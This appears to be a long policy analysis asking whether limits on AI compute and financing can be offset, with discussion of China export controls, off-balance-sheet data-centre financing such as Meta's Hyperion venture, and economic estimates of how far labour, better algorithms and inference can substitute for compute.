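The controls left China with much less compute than the United States. In May 2025 Epoch AI found that about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify was in the United States and 15% was in China. The count covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners had become more secretive. It also sorted clusters by location, so chips that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia did not count as Chinese.

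The capability gap looks smaller. Epoch AI's 2026 measure puts open models, whose weights anyone can download, about four months behind the best models overall. That lag is only a proxy for China's, but Chinese companies now make most of the leading open models. Epoch's earlier comparison by country found that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, placed two Chinese models four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks.

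When models improve quickly, a lag of a few months can represent a large gap in compute. Suppose more chips and better methods together multiply the effective compute behind the best models by ten each year. The leader would then have 2.2 times as much effective compute as a developer four months behind, and 3.8 times as much as one seven months behind. A developer with the same methods as the leader and a fifth of the compute would be a little over eight months behind.

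On these invented growth figures, Chinese developers do better than their chips alone would suggest. This does not show that they have worked around most of the limit, as some people conclude, because an offset share compares what moved with what the limit removed, and nobody knows what Chinese companies would have built without the controls. They have strong engineers and plenty of money, and might have caught up with the Americans or passed them. If so, a lag of four to seven months would be the effect of the controls. If they would have been seven months behind anyway, the same lag would mean the controls had not added to it.

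A developer can also stay close behind the leader for reasons unrelated to limits on compute. It can read published research, build on open models and learn from a rival's product which ideas work. Developers in countries that face no controls do the same. The gap between the first company to reach a capability and the next few is therefore a poor guide to how much compute each has.

The third difficulty is that a developer needs compute for experiments and customers as well as for training its best model. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 20,000 for its main training run. A limit cuts its total to 50,000, and no compute moves elsewhere, so the offset share is zero. The company can still use 20,000 chips for that run and produce the same model on the same day, but it has 30,000 chips left for everything else instead of 80,000. Anyone who compared only the best models would wrongly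 conclude that the limit had failed, because they would miss the loss of half the company's compute.

Something like this may have happened in China. Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a lot to research on its next models. Tencent spent less than planned on equipment in 2025 because it could not get enough AI chips. A shortage of chips for experiments could also slow progress later, because one year's experiments shape the next year's models. Tao cites a CNBC report that the gap between Chinese and American models could widen through 2027 if it becomes harder both to get Nvidia chips and to use distillation.

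The controls have very likely reduced the total compute available to Chinese developers, because rented and domestic chips have not ended the shortage. They have probably slowed Chinese progress too, but the evidence does not show by how many months. Among the responses to the controls, redesigned chips, overseas rentals and smuggling are displacement in the ordinary sense, and smuggling seems to have been much smaller than the other two. Efficient training and distillation would have happened to some extent without the controls, so only the additional effort that the controls prompted counts toward the offset share.

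### Why a domestic cap would be different

The United States is trying to limit companies in China, and the Chinese government wants those companies to succeed. It subsidises chipmakers, tells companies which processors to buy and has promised countermeasures against the November 2026 rule. No UK bank had that kind of help when its capital requirement rose. A government that capped its own developers could inspect their data centres and question their staff, and executives who broke the law would risk prison at home. It would not have to rely on a chip seller to find out who was renting from a data centre abroad. For these reasons, the offset share for the companies covered should be lower under a domestic cap than under export controls.

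Other differences suggest the opposite. American developers have more capital than most Chinese ones and could build or rent data centres in many countries. If the cap applied only in the United States, foreign rivals could take over the work without evading it, and they might get the chips that capped companies could no longer use, the reverse of the shift Kress expects. But if the cap covered the leading companies, they would have fewer ways to compensate by copying, because nobody else would have a better model to distil.

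The two policies also have different standards for success. Export controls have worked if China is further behind than it would otherwise have been, even if both countries keep building more capable systems. A safety cap works only if it prevents the most dangerous systems from being built, or delays them until someone knows how to control them. A four-month delay might be worth having in a contest between countries, but its value for safety would depend on what developers could make safe in that time.

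## How AI companies borrow when lenders reach their limits

A government could try to limit an AI developer's capital as well as its chips, but none appears to cap how much AI developers may borrow. The nearest thing to a cap is an October 2026 proposal from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *IWF sieht drei Hauptrisiken für Finanzstabilität* (Bentzien, 2026) reports that the IMF wants authorities to curb leverage in AI and private credit, partly through capital and concentration requirements on banks' exposures. For now, the evidence comes from looser limits that banks, their regulators and rating agencies set for reasons largely unrelated to AI.

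International rules cap a bank's exposure to one borrower, or a group of connected borrowers, at 25% of its core capital. For JPMorgan, which has roughly $300 billion of such capital, the limit is about $75 billion. Banks also set their own lower limits, and AI loans have been reaching those. Rating agencies don't cap borrowing, but they can downgrade a company that borrows too much relative to its earnings, which can raise the interest it pays on new debt.

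### How debt leaves the balance sheet

Large technology companies that run data centres on a huge scale, such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, go by the name of *hyperscalers*. They still borrow mostly by selling ordinary bonds. But they have also turned to an arrangement that keeps debt out of their accounts, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, described in March 2026. In outline, it works like this:

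1. The hyperscaler and an investment firm set up a separate company, and the investment firm usually owns most of it.
2. The separate company borrows money and builds a data centre or buys chips.
3. The hyperscaler rents what the separate company owns, and the rent covers the interest and gradually repays the debt.
4. The hyperscaler often guarantees some of the property's value in case it stops renting.

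If the hyperscaler had borrowed the money itself, its accounts would show the whole debt. Under US accounting rules, a tenant records the rent it has committed to pay only when the lease begins, and records a guarantee only to the extent that it will probably have to pay. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) calls the result "shadow borrowing", because the obligations work much like debt. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), a survey of other organisations' findings, five large technology companies had off-balance-sheet commitments equal to 113% of their adjusted debt.

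### Meta's Hyperion data centre

In October 2025, Meta moved Hyperion, a data centre under construction in Louisiana, into a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. The buildings, power and cooling would cost about $27 billion, excluding the chips. Blue Owl's funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%, according to Fortune (2025). Blue Owl's side initially put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta took out $3 billion, according to Verdict. Blue Owl raised part of its capital through debt, so its cash and the project's borrowing cannot simply be added together. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) put the borrowing at $26 billion, nearly the full cost of the project. The bond manager PIMCO was the main lender, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds.

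Investors lent almost the whole cost of the site because Meta took on most of the risk. They would not normally lend so much for a building that only one tenant has agreed to use. Meta's leases have a first term of only four years, but it guaranteed the site's value for the first 16 years of operation. If it leaves and the site is worth less than the guaranteed amount, Meta must pay the venture cash, up to a cap. Shaping Tomorrow puts the guarantee at $28 billion.

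Suppose Meta leaves after four years, when the guaranteed value is $20 billion and the site would sell for $8 billion. Meta pays the $12 billion difference, so the venture has $20 billion for its lenders. findvalue23's *Study*, an investor's blog post based on an analysis by the rating agency S&P, describes further promises about construction. The table combines these promises with Meta's own account.

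| What goes wrong | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The site opens late | Meta pays full rent and gets credits back over time |
| Construction costs exceed 105% of the budget | Meta |
| Meta leaves within 16 years and the site has lost value | Meta, up to the cap |
| The loss exceeds the cap, or Meta cannot pay | The venture's owners, then its bondholders |
| The site loses value after 16 years | The venture's owners, then its bondholders |

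Meta has gained some flexibility, because it can leave at little cost if it no longer needs the site but other companies do. But if demand for AI computing falls everywhere, the site will lose value just when Meta wants to leave, and the guarantee will cost the most. Meta would then be in much the same position as if it had borrowed the money.

Meta's auditor, EY, listed the decision to keep the venture off the balance sheet as a key audit matter. Auditors use this label for judgements that were especially difficult to check. GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) calls the listing a warning, but it does not mean that EY thought Meta was wrong.

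Meta may have been avoiding a limit. It could have borrowed the money itself, since it sold $30 billion of ordinary bonds in the same month, and doing so would have been cheaper. The venture's bonds yielded about 2.25 percentage points more than US government bonds, compared with about 1.1 points more for Meta's longest bonds. On $27 billion, the difference comes to about $300 million a year. In the terms of the migration condition, Meta was willing to pay more than a percentage point extra to use the other channel.

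Part of that money paid for the option to leave. The rest probably paid for keeping some debt off Meta's balance sheet, which matters to shareholders and may help protect its rating. But rating agencies can consider Meta's promises to the venture as well as the debt it reports. S&P rated the venture's bonds only one notch below Meta's own because it was relying on those promises. If agencies count such promises in full when they rate Meta itself, the structure reduces Meta's reported debt but does not let it borrow more before reaching the agencies' limit.

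### Chips as security

A developer or a cloud company can also borrow against its chips. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, arranged a $2.6 billion loan in July 2025 to buy equipment for a contract with OpenAI. A subsidiary borrowed the money at 4 percentage points above a benchmark rate, and the lenders have a claim on the equipment and the income from the contract.

Lenders value the contract more than the chips. AI hardware lasts only four to six years, according to Shaping Tomorrow, so a lender who seized the chips near the end of a five-year loan would get little for them. The lender would also be selling just after a large customer had stopped paying, when others are likely to be selling chips too. A house, by contrast, may have gained value by the time a mortgage borrower defaults.

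Private credit funds have financed chips in a similar way. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo led $3.5 billion of financing for a fund that was buying $5.4 billion of computing equipment to lease to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. If investors supplied the other $1.9 billion as equity, the fund's leverage was about 2.8:1, far below a bank's. SpaceX has since bought xAI. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that SpaceX raised $32 billion of debt in November 2026 to pay for access to chips, and counts this among the off-balance-sheet deals meant to take pressure off technology companies' credit ratings.

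xAI may also have chosen a lease to save money. It had paid 12.5% interest on some of its own debt in 2025, and a lender who can take back the chips should accept a lower rate. Leasing can also save tax, because an owner with profits can use equipment deductions that a company without profits cannot, and can charge a lower rent as a result. So the same structure that cost Meta extra may have saved xAI money. Comparing the lease with the cost of ordinary debt is one of the few ways outsiders can tell the two motives apart, and it works only when the terms are public.

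### When the supplier pays

Chip companies help finance their customers' purchases. Nvidia has invested in several of its largest customers, including the fund that leases chips to xAI. It has also agreed to buy, until April 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others, under a $6.3 billion order that CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025. That guarantee makes it easier for CoreWeave to borrow, although Nvidia has not lent it anything.

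The IMF reviewed 14 circular deals since 2023, in which AI companies financed one another (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). The deals exchanged about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments, or about 68 cents of financing per dollar of committed revenue.

These totals can exaggerate how much new money is available. Brokers' loans did so in 1929, when investment trusts lent the proceeds of their own share sales back to the market. If a chip company invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the company's chips, the developer's equity and the chip company's sales each rise by $10 billion, but no cash comes in from outside the two companies. The developer still gets the chips without borrowing, so a limit on its bank loans would not have stopped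 the purchase.

Supplier financing is risky because the supplier's losses come at the same time. If demand for computing falls, Nvidia sells fewer chips, its shares in customers lose value and it has to pay on its guarantees. Lenders face a similar risk, according to Vamvakidis and Wu, because trouble at one company in the circle would lower the expected revenue of the others and weaken the debt that depends on that revenue. A bank that lends to four such companies is less diversified than it would appear from its records.

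### Banks that have lent enough

By the spring of 2026, several large banks had little capacity left for data-centre loans. The clearest case was $38 billion of construction loans for Oracle-linked sites in Texas and Wisconsin. Exame's *Grandes bancos buscam repassar risco de dívidas bilionárias ligadas a data centers* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG had spent more than six months trying to pass parts of these loans to others. According to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, individual banks were reaching their internal limits on concentrated risk, and some had offered the loans to nonbank buyers at a discount.

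Selling a loan below face value is fairly good evidence that a bank has reached a limit, because the bank loses money on the sale. It could also mean that the bank has become pessimistic about the loan. Nadig's *AI Risk Is 'Moving Somewhere Harder to See'* relays a report from late November that Citigroup, JPMorgan and other banks were trying to sell AI debt. In some cases they wanted to make room for more of it, which a pessimistic bank would not want to do. The same report cautions that banks clean up their balance sheets every December anyway.

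The French bank Crédit Agricole approached other lenders to sell HK$150 million (US$19 million) of a loan for a Hong Kong data centre after reaching its own cap on lending to the sector, according to Bloomberg's sources in *Hong Kong data centre loan sale shows banks limiting sector exposure* (The Business Times). If one of them buys the loan, the offset share is 100%, as it was when US banks sold company loans to nonbanks. A sale to a bank with little exposure to the sector would still serve the cap's purpose, which is to keep one bank from having too much at stake in one industry.

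Banks make other sales for several reasons at once. A group of banks led by Morgan Stanley planned to sell $15 billion of debt on a site in Texas that Anthropic is renting, with Google guaranteeing the lease. The banks intended to replace their loans with bonds as soon as the developer had drawn the money. Colliander (2026), in *Bankernas AI-larm*, reports that bonds were faster and cheaper and that the sale would free the banks to lend again. Banks have financed construction this way for decades, so the plan alone doesn't show that any of these banks had reached a limit.

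### Selling the risk and keeping the loan

A bank can pay investors to cover losses on its loans instead of selling them, which bankers call a significant or synthetic risk transfer. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of AI loans and needs equity of 10%, or $1 billion. Investors agree to cover the first $2 billion of losses and deposit that amount in cash. The remaining $8 billion is much safer for the bank, and if its risk weight falls from 100% to 20%, the bank needs only $160 million of equity. This frees $840 million, enough to support another $8.4 billion of loans.

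The bank is better protected against losses on the old loans. But if it lends the $8.4 billion to more AI projects, the industry's debt to the bank nearly doubles. A regulator who set the 10% requirement to slow lending would see little effect.

These transfers are also common outside AI. iProUP's *JPMorgan y Citi activan una estrategia para blindarse ante la deuda* (2026) cites a European Central Bank estimate that they cover about €630 billion of euro-area bank loans, with investors protecting banks against €120 billion of losses. A typical transfer covers loans to hundreds of unrelated companies. Data-centre loans are less suitable than most because they depend on a few tenants and on buildings that may be late or over budget, and investors charge more to take on that risk.

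Some of the risk also returns to the banks. BIS notes that banks provide funding lines to the separate companies that own data centres. Banks also extend credit lines to private credit funds. Shaping Tomorrow's survey cites a Financial Stability Board estimate of around $220 billion for these lines, and other estimates as high as $500 billion. These figures cover all kinds of private credit lending, so the AI share is unknown.

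### What central banks make of it

Central banks have grown more worried over the year. In January 2026, BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) judged the risks to financial stability moderate. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence that AI borrowing was crowding out other borrowers, though it said UK regulators were thoroughly testing the more complex risk transfers. The November edition (2026) called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. The Bank was more worried about connections and secrecy than about the amount of debt alone.

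The Bank of England did not respond by restricting lending. On the day it published the November report, it set out plans to lower capital requirements for some British banks, which Bloomberg says would free around £100 billion for lending. The plans are not about AI, and Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the plans favour banks with mostly domestic business. Still, a regulator that wanted to slow AI investment through the banks would have to raise capital requirements.

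Displaced AI debt is not necessarily more dangerous than a bank loan. Hyperion's bonds run until 2049, and bondholders cannot demand early repayment, unlike the companies that lent to New York brokers in 1929. Borrowers are more fragile when a short-term loan comes due and they cannot borrow in the market to replace it.

### What a cap on bank lending would reach

Strategists at Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that data centres would cost about $3 trillion by 2028 and that the largest companies could pay for half of that from their own cash flow. They expected private credit to supply $800 billion of the rest, corporate bonds $200 billion, other traded debt $150 billion and a mixture of sources $350 billion. Even if that whole mixture were bank loans, a government cap on bank lending to AI developers and the companies that build for them could directly affect only about 12% of the spending.

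The bond forecast has already proved much too low. Milliken and Seers report that hyperscalers alone were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. Hyperscalers' share of the world's investment-grade bond sales (bonds from companies with good credit ratings) rose from less than 1% in 2024 to 10%, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. A cap on bank loans would not limit this bond borrowing.

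A leverage cap would also not cover equity. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. State funds can invest on a scale that few banks would attempt, and for reasons other than profit. In October 2025, Abu Dhabi's MGX, BlackRock, Nvidia and others agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers in a deal worth about $40 billion, with backing from Kuwait's and Singapore's state investors.

But a cap could have a larger effect than 12% suggests, because banks matter most at the start of a project. Many bond investors want a finished building with a tenant paying rent, so developers borrow from banks during construction and repay them later. These loans may not appear in a count of who finally paid for the site, but without them some projects would start late or not at all. A cap that included banks' credit lines to private funds would have an even larger effect.

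How much lending would move elsewhere also depends on the state of the market. In a boom, funds and bond buyers compete for AI debt and would quickly replace a bank that stopped lending. By late November 2026, the cost of insuring Oracle's and CoreWeave's debt against default had reached a record, and the Bank of England had noticed private credit funds turning down some AI deals. A bank that stopped lending then would have been hard to replace. The offset share is therefore likely to be highest in a boom, which is also when a regulator would most want the cap to work.

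A government could cover more borrowing channels by limiting the borrower instead of the lender, as US margin rules eventually did. The limit would have to count leases and guarantees as well as loans, or every large company could avoid it with a deal like Hyperion. It would still not affect a company that pays from its own profits.

Either kind of cap would constrain companies without such profits the most. An independent developer that loses its bank loans would need a rich partner to guarantee its leases, as Google does for Anthropic in Texas, or might have to leave the largest projects to Google.

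## Estimates of what can replace compute in AI development

A developer that cannot finance or buy more chips can still try to get more out of the ones it has. It can hire researchers to plan experiments more carefully, look for training methods that need less compute, or run a weaker model for longer on each answer. If these options work well, the developer regains much of the capability that a cap took away, without breaking the rule. Otherwise, each extra unit of compute is worth more to the developer, so it has more reason to pay for chips that the cap does not reach.

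### Halving compute in a simple model

Economists use a production function to describe how much output a firm gets from each combination of inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a common one to AI research. With equal weights on compute and labour, it is

research effort = [½ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

K is the compute available for research, L is labour, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is above 1, compute and labour replace each other readily. When it is below 1, a shortage of either limits what the other can achieve. At exactly 1, the formula becomes √(K × L).

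Suppose K and L both start at 1, which makes research effort 1, and a cap then cuts K to 0.5. If σ is 2, effort returns to 1 when ½√0.5 + ½√L = 1, so L must rise to 1.67. If σ is 0.5, effort is 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). With K at 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 0.5/L, so effort stays below 1 however large L becomes.

| Elasticity | Research effort after the cap, same labour | Share of the loss that 50% more labour restores | Labour needed to restore all of it |
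|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 75% | 1.67 times |
| 1 | 71% | 54% | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 69% | 40% | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 67% | 25% | no amount is enough |

The elasticity hardly changes the immediate loss, but it strongly affects how much of that loss the developer can recover by hiring.

Giving labour and compute equal weight is a compromise. Ben Cottier and colleagues put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing models, while Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give labour about two thirds of the weight at OpenAI. A cap on compute slows development more if compute has a larger weight.

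### Opposite results from the same four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how laboratories responded to prices. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to a researcher's pay, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about three times as much compute per researcher when σ is 0.5, ten times as much when σ is 1, and a hundred times as much when σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu compiled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, using headcounts, company accounts, job advertisements and chip rental prices.

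When K is measured as raw compute, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58. At that value, a laboratory that lost half its research compute could restore its research effort by using about 1.6 times as much labour.

They then measured K as the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the size of its largest models. The idea is that a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers have to test it near full size. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour cannot replace lost experiments at all.

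The two versions give different results because compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, while near-full-size experiments became more expensive relative to pay as models grew rapidly. Laboratories bought so much more compute as its relative price fell that compute and researchers look like good substitutes. But laboratories also spent a growing share of their money on compute as large experiments became more expensive, as they would if researchers could not replace it.

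Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. In favour of the version based on large experiments, they note that accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. But they had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. As they acknowledge, this assumption makes the number of large experiments per laboratory constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation they estimated, so the very close fit of this version is partly automatic.

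The assumed third may also be far from the true figure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments in 2024 as for final training runs. The error would matter only if the ratio changed over the decade, because the method allows for fixed differences between laboratories.

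The result for raw compute is also sensitive to the data and prices used. With only data from 2020 onwards, the estimated elasticity was 1.49, but it was too uncertain to rule out a value below 1. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the estimate fell to 0.89. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 would make compute and labour complements rather than substitutes. A laboratory with half its compute would then need 2.1 times the labour.

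A more basic problem is that the method assumes every laboratory can buy as much compute and hire as many researchers as it wants at the going price. During a chip shortage or a hiring race, spending partly reflects what was available. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the estimates inconclusive. That seems right, since these are the only direct estimates for AI research and they do not establish whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

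### How tightly experiments limit progress

Because there is little direct evidence, researchers have argued from other industries and from the daily work of AI developers. Their arguments are mostly about a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without additional hardware. Compute is fixed in that scenario, so the same arguments apply to a developer under a cap.

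Epoch AI has suggested that compute would stop a software intelligence explosion early. Lacking a good estimate for AI, it cited a study of US manufacturing by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates that, at this elasticity, even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could make progress only about six times faster if compute is fixed and has the same weight as research labour.

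Davidson considers that ceiling implausibly low and gives several reasons why factories are a poor guide:

- Studies of manufacturing compare firms whose ratio of labour to capital differs by a factor of about two, which says little about a thousandfold change.
- They measure the effect of more workers, while AI researchers could also become faster and more able.
- Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful.
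- When a training method becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of the same capability on the same chips.

The last reason seems the strongest. One objection is that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, which keep growing. Davidson answers that progress in algorithms has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but weaker evidence that compute hardly matters, since laboratories were also hiring quickly and running many more small experiments.

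His own best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 times today's pace or higher. The estimate relies heavily on his judgement of what researchers could do with the same chips, informed by conversations with some of them. He does not claim that compute stops mattering. He gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective compute by 100,000 within a year.

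The estimates have similar implications for a cap that halves compute. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, a developer needs 2.7 times the labour to maintain its research effort, and with 0.83 it needs 2.2 times. Either increase would require a huge amount of hiring at a company that already employs thousands of people.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee had 30 digital copies who thought 30 times as fast, which multiplies labour by 900. They guessed that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. In the equal-weights formula, doubling the pace of progress corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5 and a twentyfold increase to about 0.93, so the guesses cover Epoch AI's position and most of Davidson's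 range.

Most of the interviewees named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. Interviewees also saw ways to waste less compute, such as catching subtle bugs, stopping failing runs early and testing ideas on smaller models. However, results from small models can be misleading. One interviewee gave the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2. A developer limited to small models might have dropped the method.

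The interviewers spoke to only five people, all from their own networks, and the scenario assumed that compute would keep growing at its usual rate. One interviewee thought a company with so much labour would use it to obtain more compute. Under a cap, a company could put some of that effort into finding compute the cap doesn't cover.

### How fast algorithms improve

*Algorithmic progress* is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, a developer whose compute is halved can match its previous best model about eight months later. Algorithmic progress also means that a legal threshold fixed in units of compute covers fewer of the models with a given capability each year.

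Estimates of how quickly compute requirements fall differ widely, and Cunningham and colleagues list several. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for pretraining, the main run on large amounts of text, fell threefold a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. For the whole development process, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated 3.5-fold in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, while Epoch AI estimated tenfold in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) cite a range of two- to sixfold in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. The highest figures, 16- to 60-fold, come from Aaron Scher's analysis of how quickly developers catch up with existing capabilities.

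| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to make up for a halving | Time to make up for a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 21 months | 5.7 years |
| 3-fold | 8 months | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 5 months | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 4 months | 12 months |
| 16-fold | 3 months | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months |

Much of the disagreement between estimates is about what to count. Estimates for pretraining leave out later stages, in which a model learns to reason or use tools. Estimates for catching up with leading developers can include gains from distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, so they are the least relevant to a cap on every leading developer.

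Algorithmic progress is also hard to measure. Researchers usually calculate it as the improvement that growth in compute does not explain, so any error in the compute figures, which few developers now publish, carries over into the estimate. The statistical range around the 3.5-fold estimate runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, which includes most of the other estimates.

These times do not measure the offset share, because a developer without the limit would have benefited from the same progress. As with DeepSeek's efficiency gains, only progress prompted by the limit counts toward that share.

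Algorithmic progress could also slow down under a cap, for two reasons. Many improvements seem to work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose both are 100, so capability is 10,000, and a cap cuts T to 50. Capability falls to 50 × 50 = 2,500, and better algorithms do nothing to raise it, because the developer lacks the compute to exploit them. In the usual model, capability is A × T. It would fall only to 5,000, and doubling A would restore it. Gundlach's finding that progress is faster for large models suggests that the truth is somewhere between these.

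Finding better algorithms also takes compute. Experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, by You's estimate, and researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies. This shows how much developers value experiments, but not how much they would lose by running fewer, since a laboratory that had to cancel half its experiments would presumably cancel the least promising ones.

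### Time horizons under slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues tried to estimate how slower growth in compute would affect overall AI progress. They measured progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that time horizons in software work doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

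Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

C is training compute, E is compute for experiments, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. F is an unspecified function that converts effective compute into a time horizon. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much experiments help, and the higher β (beta) is, the harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

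Slower growth in compute therefore slows growth in both the size of training runs and the number of experiments that lead to better algorithms. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow together, and if F keeps the same shape, the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of compute.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. A system that completes month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

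The model's strongest assumption is that experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, which means researchers, human or AI, cannot make up for missing compute. When Whitfill and colleagues added human labour with an elasticity of 1, halving compute growth reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But the calculation kept hiring on its existing path, so this small difference does not show how much a company short of compute would gain by hiring faster.

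They also used different sizes of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models to check whether F has kept a steady shape. Within each family, where the algorithms were the same, more compute brought roughly proportional gains in time horizon, with some levelling off at the top. If the levelling off is real, delays become longer, and the delay for week-long tasks, for example, grows from two years to seven. Two model families are weak evidence for either proportional gains or levelling off.

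The calendar dates already look doubtful. METR reported in January 2026 that time horizons had been doubling about every three months since 2024, much faster than the trend behind the forecast. If compute growth did not speed up as much, this is evidence against strict proportionality, but too few developers disclose their training compute for anyone to check. The direction of the result is more credible than its size, because when compute for both training and experiments grows more slowly, algorithms have to improve faster than before to keep the same pace.

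### Spending more compute on each answer

A model can also use more inference compute by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a pattern in which multiplying inference compute by a given factor raises accuracy by a roughly constant amount. If using ten times as much compute raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, reaching 70% takes about a hundred times the original amount.

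Cunningham and colleagues collected figures that imply roughly how much extra inference compute can make up for less training compute. They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines many tests into one score. By their estimate, doubling training compute raises the score by about 4.5 points. They also infer that one point is worth as much in AI research as 16–35% more inference compute. Together, these estimates imply that a model trained with half the compute would need two to four times as much inference compute to do the same research work, and a model trained with a tenth would need about 9 to 90 times as much.

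The inference part of this calculation comes from a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, which predates models trained to reason at length. Cunningham and colleagues warn that it is out of date and combines results from different tasks and generations of models. Newer models may make the trade more favourable, but the wide range fairly reflects what is known.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much the developer uses the model. Suppose training normally takes 100 units of compute and serving customers takes another 100. If a limit cuts training to 50 units, serving customers at the same quality would take between 200 and 400, far more than the developer saved. But if the developer uses the model only for internal research, which normally takes 5 units, that use would rise to between 10 and 20. A cap on training alone could therefore keep a capability out of mass-market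 products while still letting a small group inside the company use it. If the cap covers inference too, the developer has to take the extra compute from its other uses.

The trade also stops working when extra attempts no longer help. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, 22 attempts give it a 90% chance of at least one correct answer. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it needs about 2,300 attempts for the same chance. If it lacks a necessary skill, no number of attempts is enough. Extra attempts also help only if someone can recognise the correct answer. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but nobody can quickly check 2,300 proposals for a new training method, because testing each one takes an experiment. Inference is therefore a poor substitute for compute in the part of AI research where experiments limit progress.

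### AI research agents

AI agents now do a growing share of the work that counts as labour in the production function. Cunningham and colleagues cite surveys in which technical workers told METR in 2026 that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about four times. These figures are self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think the higher one is very likely an overestimate.

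If agents quadrupled research labour, they would supply more than the 2.7 times that an elasticity of 0.7 requires after compute halves, without any change in the elasticity. But faster programming speeds up research by less, since researchers still have to wait for experiments. As with algorithms, only the extra use of agents caused by the cap counts towards the offset share.

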